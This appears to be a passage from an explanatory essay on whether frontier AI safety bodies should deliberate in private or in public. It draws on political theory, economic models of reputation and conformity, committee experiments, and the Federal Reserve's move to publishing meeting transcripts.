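# Confidential versus public deliberation in frontier AI safety governance

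## What a safety body can keep confidential, and the arguments on each side

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time and the companies, or labs, that build them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Several kinds of body set safety rules for these models or check whether the labs follow them. Government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before public release. Industry forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum, let labs share information about risks. Standards bodies write technical requirements that firms adopt voluntarily or that legislatures later make compulsory. Officials from several countries meet in international committees to agree on common rules, as the Basel Committee has long done for banks.

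All of these bodies must decide how much of their deliberations outsiders may see. Hardly anyone wants a safety body to publish information hazards, meaning true information that would do harm if published, such as how to make a model help with an attack. People disagree about whether members speak more honestly and keep their word better in private, or whether secrecy mostly helps the firms that the rules should restrain. A 2013 task force report on political negotiation from the American Political Science Association (APSA) separated the harm that disclosure can do from the effect of secrecy on the quality of deliberation. A central bank, for example, has reason to keep its discussions private because publishing them would unsettle markets, even if secrecy did nothing to improve the discussions.

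### Five things to keep secret or to show

Take a committee that must decide how much testing a lab has to do before it releases a new model. It can open or close five things separately:

- the evidence that labs and others submit, such as a company's own test results;
- the discussion in which members weigh that evidence;
- individual positions and votes, which become visible through attribution, the recording of who said or voted for what;
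- the decision;
- the record of compliance, from which a reader can tell whether the labs then did the testing.

A criminal jury deliberates in private, but the public hears the evidence and the verdict. In *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, the political scientist John Ferejohn (2010) described a different arrangement, in which the members of a university department discuss a job candidate openly with one another but vote in secret. They agree that she leads her field, raise few objections, and then turn her down. No one has to explain a vote, and all that anyone can tell the candidate is that she did not get the job. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann would keep both discussions and individual votes secret in legislatures. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* reproduces, he proposes that citizens learn which bills pass and by how many votes, but not how any one legislator voted.

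It also matters whom a body keeps its secrets from. Ferejohn points out that closed meetings hide the arguments from outsiders, but members still know who made them. A secret ballot hides a member's choice from colleagues too. In his account, secret ballots chiefly protect voters from bribery and intimidation. Closed discussion keeps members from taking fixed positions for an outside audience, shields them from outside pressure, and keeps technical or dangerous subjects away from people who might misread or misuse them. If a researcher on a safety committee works for a lab and doubts its tests, she may have most reason to fear a colleague on the committee, and excluding the press would not protect her from that colleague.

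A body can publish its record after a delay of weeks or decades. According to APSA, delay works well where the harm from disclosure fades, as a market reaction does. It is less effective at protecting candour. Public records last indefinitely, so negotiators may need a delay at least as long as their political careers. If it is shorter, they are likely to speak in private as they would in public.

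The Chatham House Rule, a widely used arrangement named after the London policy institute, lets participants use whatever they hear at a meeting but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who attended. When this is not strict enough, Chatham House can hold an event "off the record". The rule suits a large meeting better than a small one. Only a handful of labs build frontier models, so a specific enough remark about one lab's training methods would probably identify the speaker even without a name.

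### Candour, binding commitments and capture

Candour in a meeting means saying what one knows and doubts, including what colleagues or one's employer would not welcome. It is separate from whether anything people agree there binds them afterwards.

A commitment binds when breaking it has serious consequences, which can come from law, monitoring or reputation. Under law, a court or regulator can fine a lab or stop a release. Under monitoring, somebody with access checks what the lab did and, if it cheated, can withhold something it wants, such as approval or membership. Reputation depends on customers, employees, governments or other labs thinking worse of a lab that breaks its word. Law and monitoring can work with much less openness than reputation. A regulator can enforce a rule that was drafted in secret, and an inspector can check compliance under a confidentiality agreement, but a lab's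 reputation suffers only among people who know both what it promised and what it did. A body that hides its decisions and compliance record from the public therefore can't rely on public reputation to enforce commitments, though its members may still care what other members think of them.

Critics of closed bodies fear regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement favour the interests of the firms they are meant to restrain. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, sets out a stricter definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School. They require that regulation depart from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", in law or in application, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient rule does not meet that test, nor does a rule that happens to suit the firms. Carpenter and Moss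 also reject the older view that incumbents always buy their regulators outright, writing that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional".

This definition of capture is weak because it depends on a notion of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest can be inferred from the statutes a legislature has passed, and conceded that there are still no agreed measures or warning signs of capture. His suggestion helps little with a voluntary forum that no statute created. Regulators can also be captured while acting in good faith. APSA observed that financial firms in the United States often get their way by persuading key officials that the health of the economy depends on supporting or deregulating them.

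### The argument for closed doors

The case for confidentiality needs four premises:

1. Members hold doubts that they would suppress before an audience.
2. Decisions get worse when members suppress their doubts.
3. Closing the doors removes the audience.
4. The terms that members reach in this way hold.

Much of the support for the claim about suppressed doubts goes back to Jon Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), which compares two eighteenth-century assemblies. The delegates who drafted the United States constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret. James Madison, one of them, later said that men who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to hold their positions for the sake of consistency, whereas in secret they stayed open to argument. The French assembly of 1789 to 1791 met in public. Its radical members insisted on roll-call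 votes so that lists of those who had opposed radical measures could circulate in Paris, and many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster attributes the defeat of a second chamber and of an absolute royal veto largely to that fear.

The assemblies in Philadelphia and Paris differed in more than secrecy. The French delegates worked between royal troops near Versailles and crowds in the capital, so those who were frightened in 1789 feared physical harm rather than embarrassment. Ferejohn adds that the French assembly could make final decisions, while the Americans could only make a proposal.

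Later evidence bears more closely on committee work, and APSA's task force collected much of it. Jürg Steiner and colleagues read transcripts of the Swiss parliament and found far more signs that representatives were listening to one another in closed sessions than in open ones. Cornelia Ulbert and Thomas Risse found many cases in which European Union negotiators drafting papers behind closed doors went beyond their instructions to look for a compromise. American senators told a journalist in 1982 that opening committee meetings had made negotiation harder, since nobody likes to admit in public to having been wrong. The task force judged the evidence that closed doors improve deliberation to be almost indisputable.

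That verdict seems fair for the claim about listening and flexibility. But most of this work measures how people talk and whether they reach agreement, and the argument also depends on the resulting decisions being better. Members of a committee on AI testing could listen to each other well and still agree on a useless test.

John Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, disputed the premise that closed doors remove the audience. He had been a political adviser in the talks on Belgium's constitutional reform of 2010 and 2011. Information leaked so often that organisers gave each negotiator a slightly different copy of some documents, with a spelling mistake or a missing word, to trace the source. The negotiators also put pressure on one another to conform. Four of the eight parties had come in favouring a nationwide electoral district, and the other four had never explicitly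 rejected it, yet the idea disappeared without discussion. Negotiators with the most standing kept it off the agenda, and saying "twenty-seven", the number of newly elected Flemish nationalists, was enough to end the subject. This is one participant's account of one negotiation, but the mechanism is general, because members who need one another's goodwill for the next item are an audience for each other even in private.

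The premise that agreed terms will hold has the least evidence behind it. A firm that could voice its objections and changed its own position to get a deal plausibly has less reason to walk away later, but studies of listening and compromise stop at the moment of agreement. The constitution drafted in secret in Philadelphia lasted, but it doesn't support the premise either, because it became law only after public ratification in the states.

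### The argument for publicity

The opposing case rests on three premises:

1. The regulated firms have the most information and the most at stake.
2. Parties who are absent cannot object to what they cannot see.
3. A promise that nobody outside can see costs little to break.

If all three hold, a closed safety body will gradually adopt rules that suit the labs, and the labs will follow those rules only while it is convenient.

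Elster, whose work supplies much of the case for secrecy, also explains why the firms' advantage should count for more in private. He distinguishes arguing, in which people try to persuade by giving reasons, from bargaining, in which they trade votes and make threats. He holds that discussion behind closed doors is better but that there is less of it. Speakers have less need to present their proposals as good for everyone, so they bargain more. The records of the Philadelphia convention contain both. During the dispute over representation in the Senate, Gunning Bedford said that the small states might find a foreign ally, and Gouverneur Morris replied with talk of the sword and the gallows. Both sides later recast their threats as warnings. Each side's power in a bargain comes from what it can withhold. A lab could withhold access to its unreleased models and its knowledge of how they behave,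 which no other member of the committee can supply.

Elster expects an audience to produce what he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains how it works. Listeners will not accept "because it is good for us" as a reason, so a self-interested speaker has to find a principle that favours the same result. Once he has stated it in public, he looks like an opportunist if he drops it when it no longer serves him. He may eventually come to believe it, because saying one thing while thinking another is uncomfortable. Hypocrisy therefore limits what speakers can ask for, and Elster thinks this makes outcomes fairer on average. A few impartial people can start the process, because the rest imitate them out of self-interest.

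Daniel Naurin compared letters that business lobbyists sent privately to European regulators with letters open to the public, and found more self-regarding arguments in the public ones. His interviews suggest that this was because private letters had to convince officials, who responded to appeals to the public interest. Public letters would also reach the lobby's own members, half of whom, in one consultant's phrase, "demand blood". APSA adds the condition that norms of impartiality be fairly strong and corruption fairly low. With that proviso, Naurin's result suggests that the arguments people make depend on who is in the audience. A lab that makes its case privately to a government institute has to talk about safety, while in public it is also addressing its investors.

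In her 2004 article *Behind Closed Doors*, the political theorist Simone Chambers asked what kinds of reasons people give when they deliberate in public and in private. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that having to defend a position in public can push people to find their best reasons, which she calls the Socratic effect, and to find reasons that a wide and varied public could accept, which she calls the democratic effect. It can also produce what she calls plebiscitary reasons, which invoke common values but are shallow or manipulative. At their worst, in a line that Pitseys quotes, they "appeal to the worst that we have in common". In private, speakers pander less, but they can base their case on narrow interests that would not hold up in public.

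Chambers also noticed that a closed group can make up for the loss of the democratic test more easily than for the loss of the Socratic one. Its members can run the democratic test as a thought experiment, by asking whether they could defend a proposal as being in the public interest. They often cannot do the same with the Socratic test, presumably because the person whose objection would have changed their minds is absent. This is the best support for the premise about absent parties, and it leads to her remedy, which is that the more secret the debate on a fundamental question, the more it matters that every point of view is represented inside. A forum whose only members are labs does not meet that condition, however frankly they talk to one another.

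Pitseys extends the point about absence, arguing that even if confidentiality improved the discussion, the negotiators would decide what counts as an improvement, and outsiders would lack the information to check later whether the secrecy had been justified. His objection is about who gets to judge, so it does not depend on any finding about the quality of the discussion.

A promise that the public cannot see may still be binding if the law or an inspector enforces it. Breaking it has few consequences only when reputation was the sole reason to keep it, as is usually true of voluntary pledges.

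### Ways of mixing the two

Neither Elster nor Chambers wants a fully open or a fully closed body. Elster recommends closed committees followed by open debate in the full assembly, so that members can think aloud in private and then have to defend in public whatever they agreed. He judged that Philadelphia had too little publicity and Paris too much, and that the makers of Spain's 1978 constitution may have come closest to the right balance. Chambers told IVN, an American political news site, that participants must be ready to justify the secrecy itself.

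The APSA task force's compromise is to publish the rationale for a decision, with the best arguments for and against it, and keep the proceedings private. In one experiment the task force reports, opening the proceedings increased acceptance of a decision hardly more than carefully explaining it afterwards did. But acceptance is a weak test, since people may accept a bad rule if it is explained well. A larger problem, which the task force acknowledges, is that the published rationale may not be the real one, and outsiders can often find this out only by seeing the proceedings.

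### What would count for or against each premise

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members suppress doubts before an audience | Recorded dissent falls once a body starts to publish who said what | Members go on disagreeing as often, and about the same things |
| Suppressed doubts worsen decisions | Doubts that members kept to themselves later prove right | Members who expect readers prepare better, and decisions improve |
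| Closed doors remove the audience | Members contradict their employers and their chair in private | Leaks are routine, or members defer to powerful colleagues |
| Terms reached in private hold | Firms keep the terms when doing so becomes expensive | Firms reinterpret or drop the terms once costs rise |
| Firms have the most information and the most at stake | The labs' drafts pass into the rules because no one else can test them | Independent testers find what the labs know, and members act on it |
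| Absent parties cannot object | Outsiders who see the text later raise points that no member raised | The private record shows members raising those points themselves |
| Unseen promises cost little to break | Firms break unpublished promises more often than comparable public ones | Inspectors or fellow members punish breaches that the public never sees |

Some of these observations are hard to make. To learn what people say when they believe nobody will ever read it, a researcher needs a record that the speakers did not expect to become public. To tell capture from honest error, the researcher has to know what the firms intended, because a lenient rule could result from either. Dissent is easier to count, but a run of unanimous votes can mean that the members agreed or that none of them wanted to be seen disagreeing. Researchers would need something like economists' formal models of reputation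 to work out how the two cases would differ.

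## Models and experiments on speaking under observation

Economists' models of reputation assume that experts want an audience to think them competent, either because better jobs depend on it or because they enjoy the standing. Economists call these motives career concerns, and they make what experts say depend on what the audience can observe. The models reach different conclusions about whether observation helps, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether experts must work to get information, whether experts know how competent they are, and whether anyone later finds out who was right.

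### Effort

In Bengt Holmström's model, the standard starting point, a worker's output depends on ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows the worker's ability, including the worker. Employers cannot see effort or write contracts that reward it, so they estimate ability from output, and working harder raises the estimate. Employers allow for the effort they expect, so a worker who puts in less looks less able than he is.

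Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, give the condition for the worker's effort $a_t^*$ as

$$g'(a_t^*) = \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \beta^s \frac{h_\varepsilon}{h_t + s h_\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, $\beta$ discounts later rewards, $h_t$ is how precisely the audience already knows the worker's ability, and $h_\varepsilon$ is how clearly output reveals it. If $h_t$ is 1 and $h_\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to 4, the first fraction in the sum rises from 1/2 to 4/5, so effort is rewarded more. For a veteran with an $h_t$ of 9, the same fraction is only 1/10 when $h_\varepsilon$ is 1. Hansen and his co-authors therefore expect transparency to affect newcomers most.

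On a committee, effort means preparation. In *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, Gersbach and Hahn find that members work harder under transparency and are more likely to decide correctly, although transparency generally leaves them worse off. They prepare more because outsiders can judge them, which is the discipline effect. Holmström's model does not cover candour, however, because his worker has no awkward information to hold back.

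### An adviser who gives the expected answer

The conformity effect, in which people hold back dissent because outsiders can judge them, can occur only if the speaker has private information. Suppose an adviser has to report whether the world is in state A or state B, and everyone initially gives A a probability of 0.8. An able adviser sees the true state, while a less able one sees only the result of a coin flip. The adviser is equally likely to be either type and does not know which he is.

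Able advisers who see A make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of all cases, and less able advisers who see A make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Listeners who expect honest reports will therefore think an adviser who says A is able with probability 0.40/0.65, or 0.62. For an adviser who says B, the probability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.25), or 0.29. An adviser who sees B and wants to look able will therefore say A.

That hides useful evidence. Advisers see B a quarter of the time when A is true and three quarters of the time when B is true, so an honest report of B would lower the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.57. A would still be the best guess after one such report, but a second, independent report of B would lower its probability to 0.31. If both advisers saw B but say A, a committee that takes them at their word will put the probability of A at 0.97. Letting an adviser say "probably A, but only 0.57" doesn't help,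 because anyone can work out from the number what he saw.

Saying A does not improve the adviser's reputation. Once listeners realise that every adviser says A, they learn nothing from hearing it and still put the probability that he is able at 0.5. He still can't safely say B, because they may take it as a sign that he is one of the less able advisers.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, analyses the general case of one adviser who does not know his own ability. He distinguishes between observing the adviser's action and observing its outcome. In his main example, the two states are equally likely, and able people are better at recognising only one of them. Applied to model testing, this means that able testers always recognise a dangerous model but do no better than a coin flip on a safe one, while less able testers always guess. When the model is dangerous, a tester who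 said so is able with probability 2/3, and one who called it safe is certainly not. When the model is safe, either answer leaves the probability at 1/2. Calling a model dangerous is never worse for a tester's reputation and sometimes better, so testers call every model dangerous and are right half the time. Their errors are all false alarms, whereas the usual worry about conformity is false reassurance. If the audience saw only whether each call was right, and not what the call was, testers would follow their evidence and be right five times in eight.

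Prat cites evidence that American pension funds, whose sponsors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways too, and he claims only that the finding is consistent with his theory.

### If outsiders later learn the truth

Now suppose everyone eventually learns which state was true. An adviser who turns out to be right is able with probability 2/3, and one who turns out to be wrong is certainly not able, since able advisers see the truth. The table gives the reputation that an adviser who saw B can expect from each answer, if listeners believe he is honest.

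| Starting probability of A | Do outsiders learn the truth? | If he says A | If he says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.29 | 0.38 |

If the starting probability of A is 0.8, he still says A after seeing B, because he thinks A is still more likely to prove right. At 0.7, the same evidence makes him think B is more likely, and he reports it honestly. The switch comes at 0.75. If the truth never comes out, he says A whenever its starting probability is above 0.5, so the prospect of the truth coming out restores honesty only between 0.5 and 0.75. In both cases he hides very surprising evidence, which a committee most needs to hear.

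Prat also proves that an audience more likely to see results can see more of the adviser's actions without causing conformity. He concludes that bodies should not publish advice before its consequences are visible, and notes that Swedish citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. APSA wanted a release lag long enough to outlast careers, but Prat's argument implies that the lag should last until people can tell who was right.

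If a committee releases an AI model, it may find out that the model was dangerous, but if it blocks the model, it may never find out that it was safe. This matters little when everyone expects the model to be safe, because releasing it tests any false reassurance an adviser gave. But when everyone expects danger, an adviser can warn against a safe model and never be proved wrong.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting outsiders see the consequences of a decision can make them worse off when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. For example, an adviser who wants to be right calls a model safe if he puts the chance of danger at 0.43, but a committee that fears a bad release far more than a delay would want to stop the model at that probability.

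### Committees that close ranks, and members who stand out

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank 2005, final version 2007) models a group rather than a single adviser. The members want to make a good decision and to look able, but they don't know their own ability. They exchange views before voting, and the public sees what they decide but not how it turns out. Able members all see the truth, so a disagreement reveals that at least one member is not able.

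Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world and two members, each equally likely to be able or not. The public thinks each member is able with probability 0.60 if it learns that they agreed, and 0.33 if it learns that they disagreed. Members therefore have good reason to argue in private and appear united in public.

The decision can also suffer. Suppose the members should adopt a project only when both favour it. Adoption then shows the public they agreed, which is worth 0.60 to each, while rejection may mean they were split and is worth only 0.45. After a split, they are tempted to adopt a project they ought to reject. This draws them towards the less conventional choice, whereas the adviser in the worked example leans towards the expected one. Visser and Swank suggest requiring unanimity when members can't distort their information, because unanimity gives a veto to whoever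 cares least about reputation.

Their main historical example is the US government's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. CIA officials presented the plan too optimistically, and several people in the room kept serious doubts to themselves. The historian Arthur Schlesinger hesitated to object because he feared that others would find it presumptuous coming from a college professor. The meetings were secret, so the people whose judgment he feared were the other participants.

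Members who know how able they are may behave quite differently. In the worked example, an adviser who knew he was able and saw B would be certain of B and say so. If the less able advisers all played safe by saying A, saying B would prove ability, so some of them would start saying B too. Hansen and his co-authors cite Levy's *Decision making in committees* (2007) for the result that transparency makes such members take contrarian positions more often.

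Levy also finds that when votes are secret and the public sees only the group's decision, members lean towards whatever the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they otherwise would. Publishing individual votes removes this effect, although a secret committee with the right voting rule may still decide better than an open one. A rise in recorded dissent after a body opens its records therefore need not mean more candour, because some dissenters may be showing off.

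### The jar experiment

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) modeled committee members who know how good their information is and can talk before they vote, two features that earlier models had mostly kept separate. They tested the model on 132 students in Zurich in May 2013, over 20 rounds.

Each group had two voters and an observer. A fair coin decided whether the round used a blue jar or a red one. Each voter had a one in four chance of being well informed, which meant seeing a ball of the jar's true colour. Other voters saw a ball drawn from the jar, where 11 of the 20 balls had that colour, so their information was barely better than a guess. The voters sent each other a message naming a colour, chatted for 90 seconds, and voted. Blue was the status quo, and red won only if both voted for it. The observer then learned the jar's true colour and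 estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Each voter earned money in proportion to the observer's estimate for them, and nothing for a correct group decision.

Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision. Under "mild transparency", the observer also saw each vote, and under full transparency, the observer saw the messages and the chat as well. The table shows the percentage of times committees chose the wrong colour.

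| What the observer saw | Blue was true | Red was true | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Decision and votes | 15.5 | 46.1 | 30.8 |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8 | 50.7 | 33.3 |

The overall error rate was about six percentage points higher under full transparency, but with standard errors of 3.1 and 3.5 points on the two rates, that difference could easily be chance. The paper's title is stronger than this result justifies. The differences for each colour are larger and statistically significant. Voters under observation found it hard to agree on red, so committees stayed with blue more often, whether or not blue was right.

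Whether a safety committee releases or blocks a model by default would then matter a great deal. Judging by these figures, if release requires unanimity, an open committee would approve fewer dangerous models and block more safe ones than a secret one. If stopping a release requires unanimity, an open committee would let through about half of the dangerous models and a secret one about a quarter.

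The chat logs show why. Under secrecy, 92 percent of voters told their partner how good their information was, nearly always truthfully. Under full transparency, only half did. Of those who did, 80 percent claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. When a partner who claimed to be well informed named the other colour, poorly informed voters changed their vote every time under secrecy, but only 47 percent of the time under full transparency, where switching would have shown that they had been guessing.

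Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that mild transparency, in which votes are published, would work as well as secrecy because the discussion stayed private. Instead, 19 percent of well-informed voters lied to their partner about the colour they had seen. Observers who could see individual votes took no account of the group's decision, so voters lost nothing by misleading a partner and might stand out by doing so. Mild transparency is a common compromise, but in this experiment it did not protect the discussion. The payment scheme gave voters no stake in the outcome, which would have been a reason not to mislead each other.

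Other experiments have looked at what the audience learns. In *Committees of Experts in the Lab*, committees that wanted to look well informed made the information that evaluators relied on less clear, and the evaluators recognized this. Renes and Visser (2024) found in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* that evaluators learned considerably more about members' abilities when they saw statements as well as decisions. Publicity can therefore help whoever chooses the next members, even if it makes the discussion worse.

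### Negotiators and pre-meetings

Members of a safety body also negotiate, and negotiators have to look loyal as well as competent. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), a study of international bargaining, the political scientist David Stasavage argues that constituents can't easily tell a wise concession from a sign that their representative doesn't share their interests. Even negotiators who would prefer to compromise therefore hold out in public to look loyal, and some deals that both sides would have accepted fail. Behind closed doors, constituents see only the result, so negotiators gain nothing by posturing. Similarly, Fingleton and Raith argue in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* that less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the people they represent can watch, because they want to appear skilled.

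One reply is that publicity moves the real discussion elsewhere. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, predicted this before the 1993 change, when Congress was pressing the Fed to open its records. *Is Transparency to no avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2007) models how this happens in committees. If the public could watch everything, committee members would share their views and decide well, but visible disagreement would damage their reputations. They therefore meet beforehand, over lunch or in someone's office, settle on a decision and present a united front at the official meeting.

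Unlike an ordinary closed meeting, a pre-meeting has no voting rule, so seniority and rhetoric may decide the outcome. But any deal must survive the official meeting, where a member can still oppose it. Doing so damages that member's reputation, so it is worthwhile only if it stops a bad decision. The member who cares least about reputation is the most likely to dissent. That member can block a change alone under unanimity but needs colleagues' support under other voting rules. Swank and Visser conclude that publicity still does some good, because having to pass the official meeting limits how bad a deal can be.

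They also find that members would still hold pre-meetings if the public eventually learned who was right, because hearing colleagues first makes a member's public statement more likely to prove correct. Fehrler and Hughes point out that their mild transparency treatment, in which talk is private but votes are public, resembles a public meeting with a secret pre-meeting. It produced roughly the same error rates as full transparency, so making the discussion private may not restore candour if members still vote in public.

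### An adviser who works for a lab

A lab researcher on a safety committee probably knows how good her information is, because she ran the tests or knows who did. In that respect she resembles Fehrler and Hughes's voters more than Prat's adviser. But her managers care about what she says as well as how competent she is, since a warning may delay a product.

In the worked example, a little pressure is enough to silence her. Suppose everyone starts out 70 percent sure that a model is safe, her evidence points to danger, and the truth will come out later. Honesty raises her expected reputation from 0.29 to 0.38. If avoiding her managers' displeasure matters more to her than that gain, she says the model is safe. At the same odds, an independent adviser stayed honest because the truth would come out later.

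A closed session helps a lab representative speak candidly only if her managers don't hear what she said. If they hear it anyway, from a colleague in the room or from minutes sent to member companies, she could be less candid than in an open session, where the public might have given her credit for a warning that proved right. Stasavage's argument that closed doors stop negotiators from posturing for their constituents has the same weakness here, because it holds only if the constituents cannot watch, and a lab can ask its own representative for a full report.

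In *Committees As Active Audiences*, Swank and Visser find that when the evidence already favours one answer, committee members' desire to impress colleagues may hinder deliberation, while a desire to impress outsiders does not. Wanting to impress colleagues also gives members a stronger reason to inform themselves, especially on large committees. The model applies to an employer only by analogy, since the colleagues in it judge competence rather than loyalty. It does count against the premise that members who meet in private have no audience.

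No voter in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment had an employer with a stake in the committee's decision. Researchers could easily add one by paying a second observer whenever the committee chose blue and letting that observer set part of the voters' earnings.

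## The Federal Reserve after its transcripts became public

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Twelve of the 19 vote at any one time. The staff had kept word-for-word transcripts of meetings going back to 1976, but until October 1993 most members believed that no such record survived. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

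### The locked file drawers

In the early 1970s the FOMC published a detailed account of each meeting five years later, with members' names attached to their views. A law student sued to get the accounts sooner, and in 1976 the chairman, Arthur Burns, persuaded the committee to stop producing them. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, describes what followed. Staff kept taping meetings to help them write much shorter minutes, and members understood that the staff then recorded over the tapes. But Burns had told the staff to keep the typed transcripts in case the Fed had to reconstruct the old accounts. A senior official later sought permission to destroy the transcripts, but nobody would give it after the scandal over President Nixon's tapes. One former participant wrote in Forbes of having assumed that the microphones in the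 committee's table were for amplification.

By 1993 Henry Gonzalez, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, was a determined opponent of the Fed's secrecy. He wanted the Fed to videotape its meetings and release the tapes within about two months. The Fed was also failing to keep its decisions secret. The FOMC announced them six weeks after making them, yet between March 1989 and May 1993 The Wall Street Journal reported a third of them within a week of the meeting. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, thought some of these reports came from journalists piecing together members' public remarks.

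Gonzalez called the governors and regional presidents to testify and asked what records they kept. Greenspan mentioned the transcripts to his colleagues in a conference call on October 5, but nobody seems to have understood him. In a second call, on October 15, he told them plainly that unedited transcripts went back more than ten years. The president of the Chicago Fed said he would have to rewrite his testimony. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need 'Sunshine'*, several presidents were angry and others advised stonewalling.

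Accounts of the hearing on October 19 conflict. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that none of the witnesses told Congress about the transcripts. But Greenspan's opening statement, which Todd quotes, mentioned an unedited transcript that the staff kept under lock and key. When congressmen then asked about recordings, he answered only that the staff taped over them, so a listener could easily have missed that the transcripts existed. Gonzalez realized they did after a newsletter ran the story three days later, and he opened an inquiry into whether the Fed had misled Congress.

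The Fed's lawyer looked into summarising the old meetings and then discarding the transcripts. The National Archives had strong reservations, and the Justice Department had just told agencies to presume in favour of disclosure. In November the committee agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. Several members thought three years would be enough for any future records, while one governor, Lawrence Lindsey, preferred never to release the old transcripts, with delays of 30 and then 29 years as his next choices. Greenspan and others settled on five years because they believed it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend.

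The five-year lag was therefore based on a guess about litigation rather than a theory of candour. APSA recommended a lag that outlasts careers, but five years is much shorter than a governor's full term of 14 years. The lag comes closer to meeting Prat's test, because after five years people can usually see how an interest-rate decision turned out.

The members split evenly over whether to keep transcripts, detailed summaries or fuller minutes of future meetings. They kept taping meetings in the meantime, mostly because stopping would have looked terrible. In February 1995 they formally decided to publish transcripts after a five-year lag. The Fed releases a full calendar year of transcripts at a time, so some stay closed for nearly six years.

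Todd concludes that the old transcripts did the Fed virtually no harm and showed officials doing their jobs, without the scheming that some critics expected. A Reserve Bank published this conclusion, so it is not independent of the Fed. Still, the officials had not expected anyone to read what they said, which makes the old transcripts better evidence about their motives than anything they said for publication. Readers can use the transcripts to rule out crude deals more easily than to rule out that officials sincerely shared an industry's outlook.

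### Fewer voiced objections

Greenspan had told Gonzalez's committee that members tried out ideas on one another and dropped many of them. He warned that if they feared their half-formed thoughts would become public, the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to test the warning against the transcripts. They looked at what members said before the vote, because the FOMC under Greenspan nearly always voted unanimously or close to it. Ellen Meade had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker accepted Greenspan's proposal, wanted a lower interest rate or wanted a higher one. Her data contain 1,205 of these preferences and show far more dissent in speech than in votes.

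After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. An earlier version of the paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reported that the change affected opinions on both the interest rate and the committee's "bias", its indication of where rates might go next.

That is what the conformity effect predicts, but other things changed at about the same time. The years before 1993 included a recession and a long series of rate cuts, while the economy grew steadily for most of the years after. Members with less to disagree about would have dissented less even if the transcripts had stayed confidential. President Clinton also appointed several academic economists as governors, who may have argued differently from the people they replaced.

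### Longer speeches, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues studied the same event with more measures and a method that addresses some of these problems. They examined the four years on either side of the change and followed the 19 members serving when the news broke. Those 19 account for 920 of the 1,220 individual attendances at meetings in that period.

They also analyzed each meeting in two parts. In the economic discussion, members presented views they had prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion, he spoke first and proposed a decision, and the others had to respond. Any effect of publicity on preparation should therefore appear in the economic discussion, and any effect on conformity in the policy discussion, where members had a proposal to agree with.

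Their first regression compares each member with himself or herself before and after the change:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma D_t + \lambda X_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is a feature of what member $i$ said at meeting $t$, such as the number of questions. The term $\alpha_i$ is that member's usual level, so a talkative member does not distort the result. $D_t$ is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on, so $\gamma$ is the average change after members knew about the transcripts. $X_t$ covers recessions, economic uncertainty, the length of the meeting and the number of members with doctorates, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder.

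In the policy discussion, the estimate of $\gamma$ for statements is −0.99, so members made about one fewer statement per meeting, a fall of 15.7 percent from their average of 6.31 before the change. The table gives the other changes in the same form.

| Per member, per meeting | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Statements | −10% (not significant) | −15.7% |
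| Questions | −2.5% (not significant) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members said more in the policy discussion but spoke less often. By these figures, the average statement grew from about 49 words to about 75. Greenspan had predicted a very similar change, and Todd writes that even a casual reader of the transcripts will notice the more formal tone.

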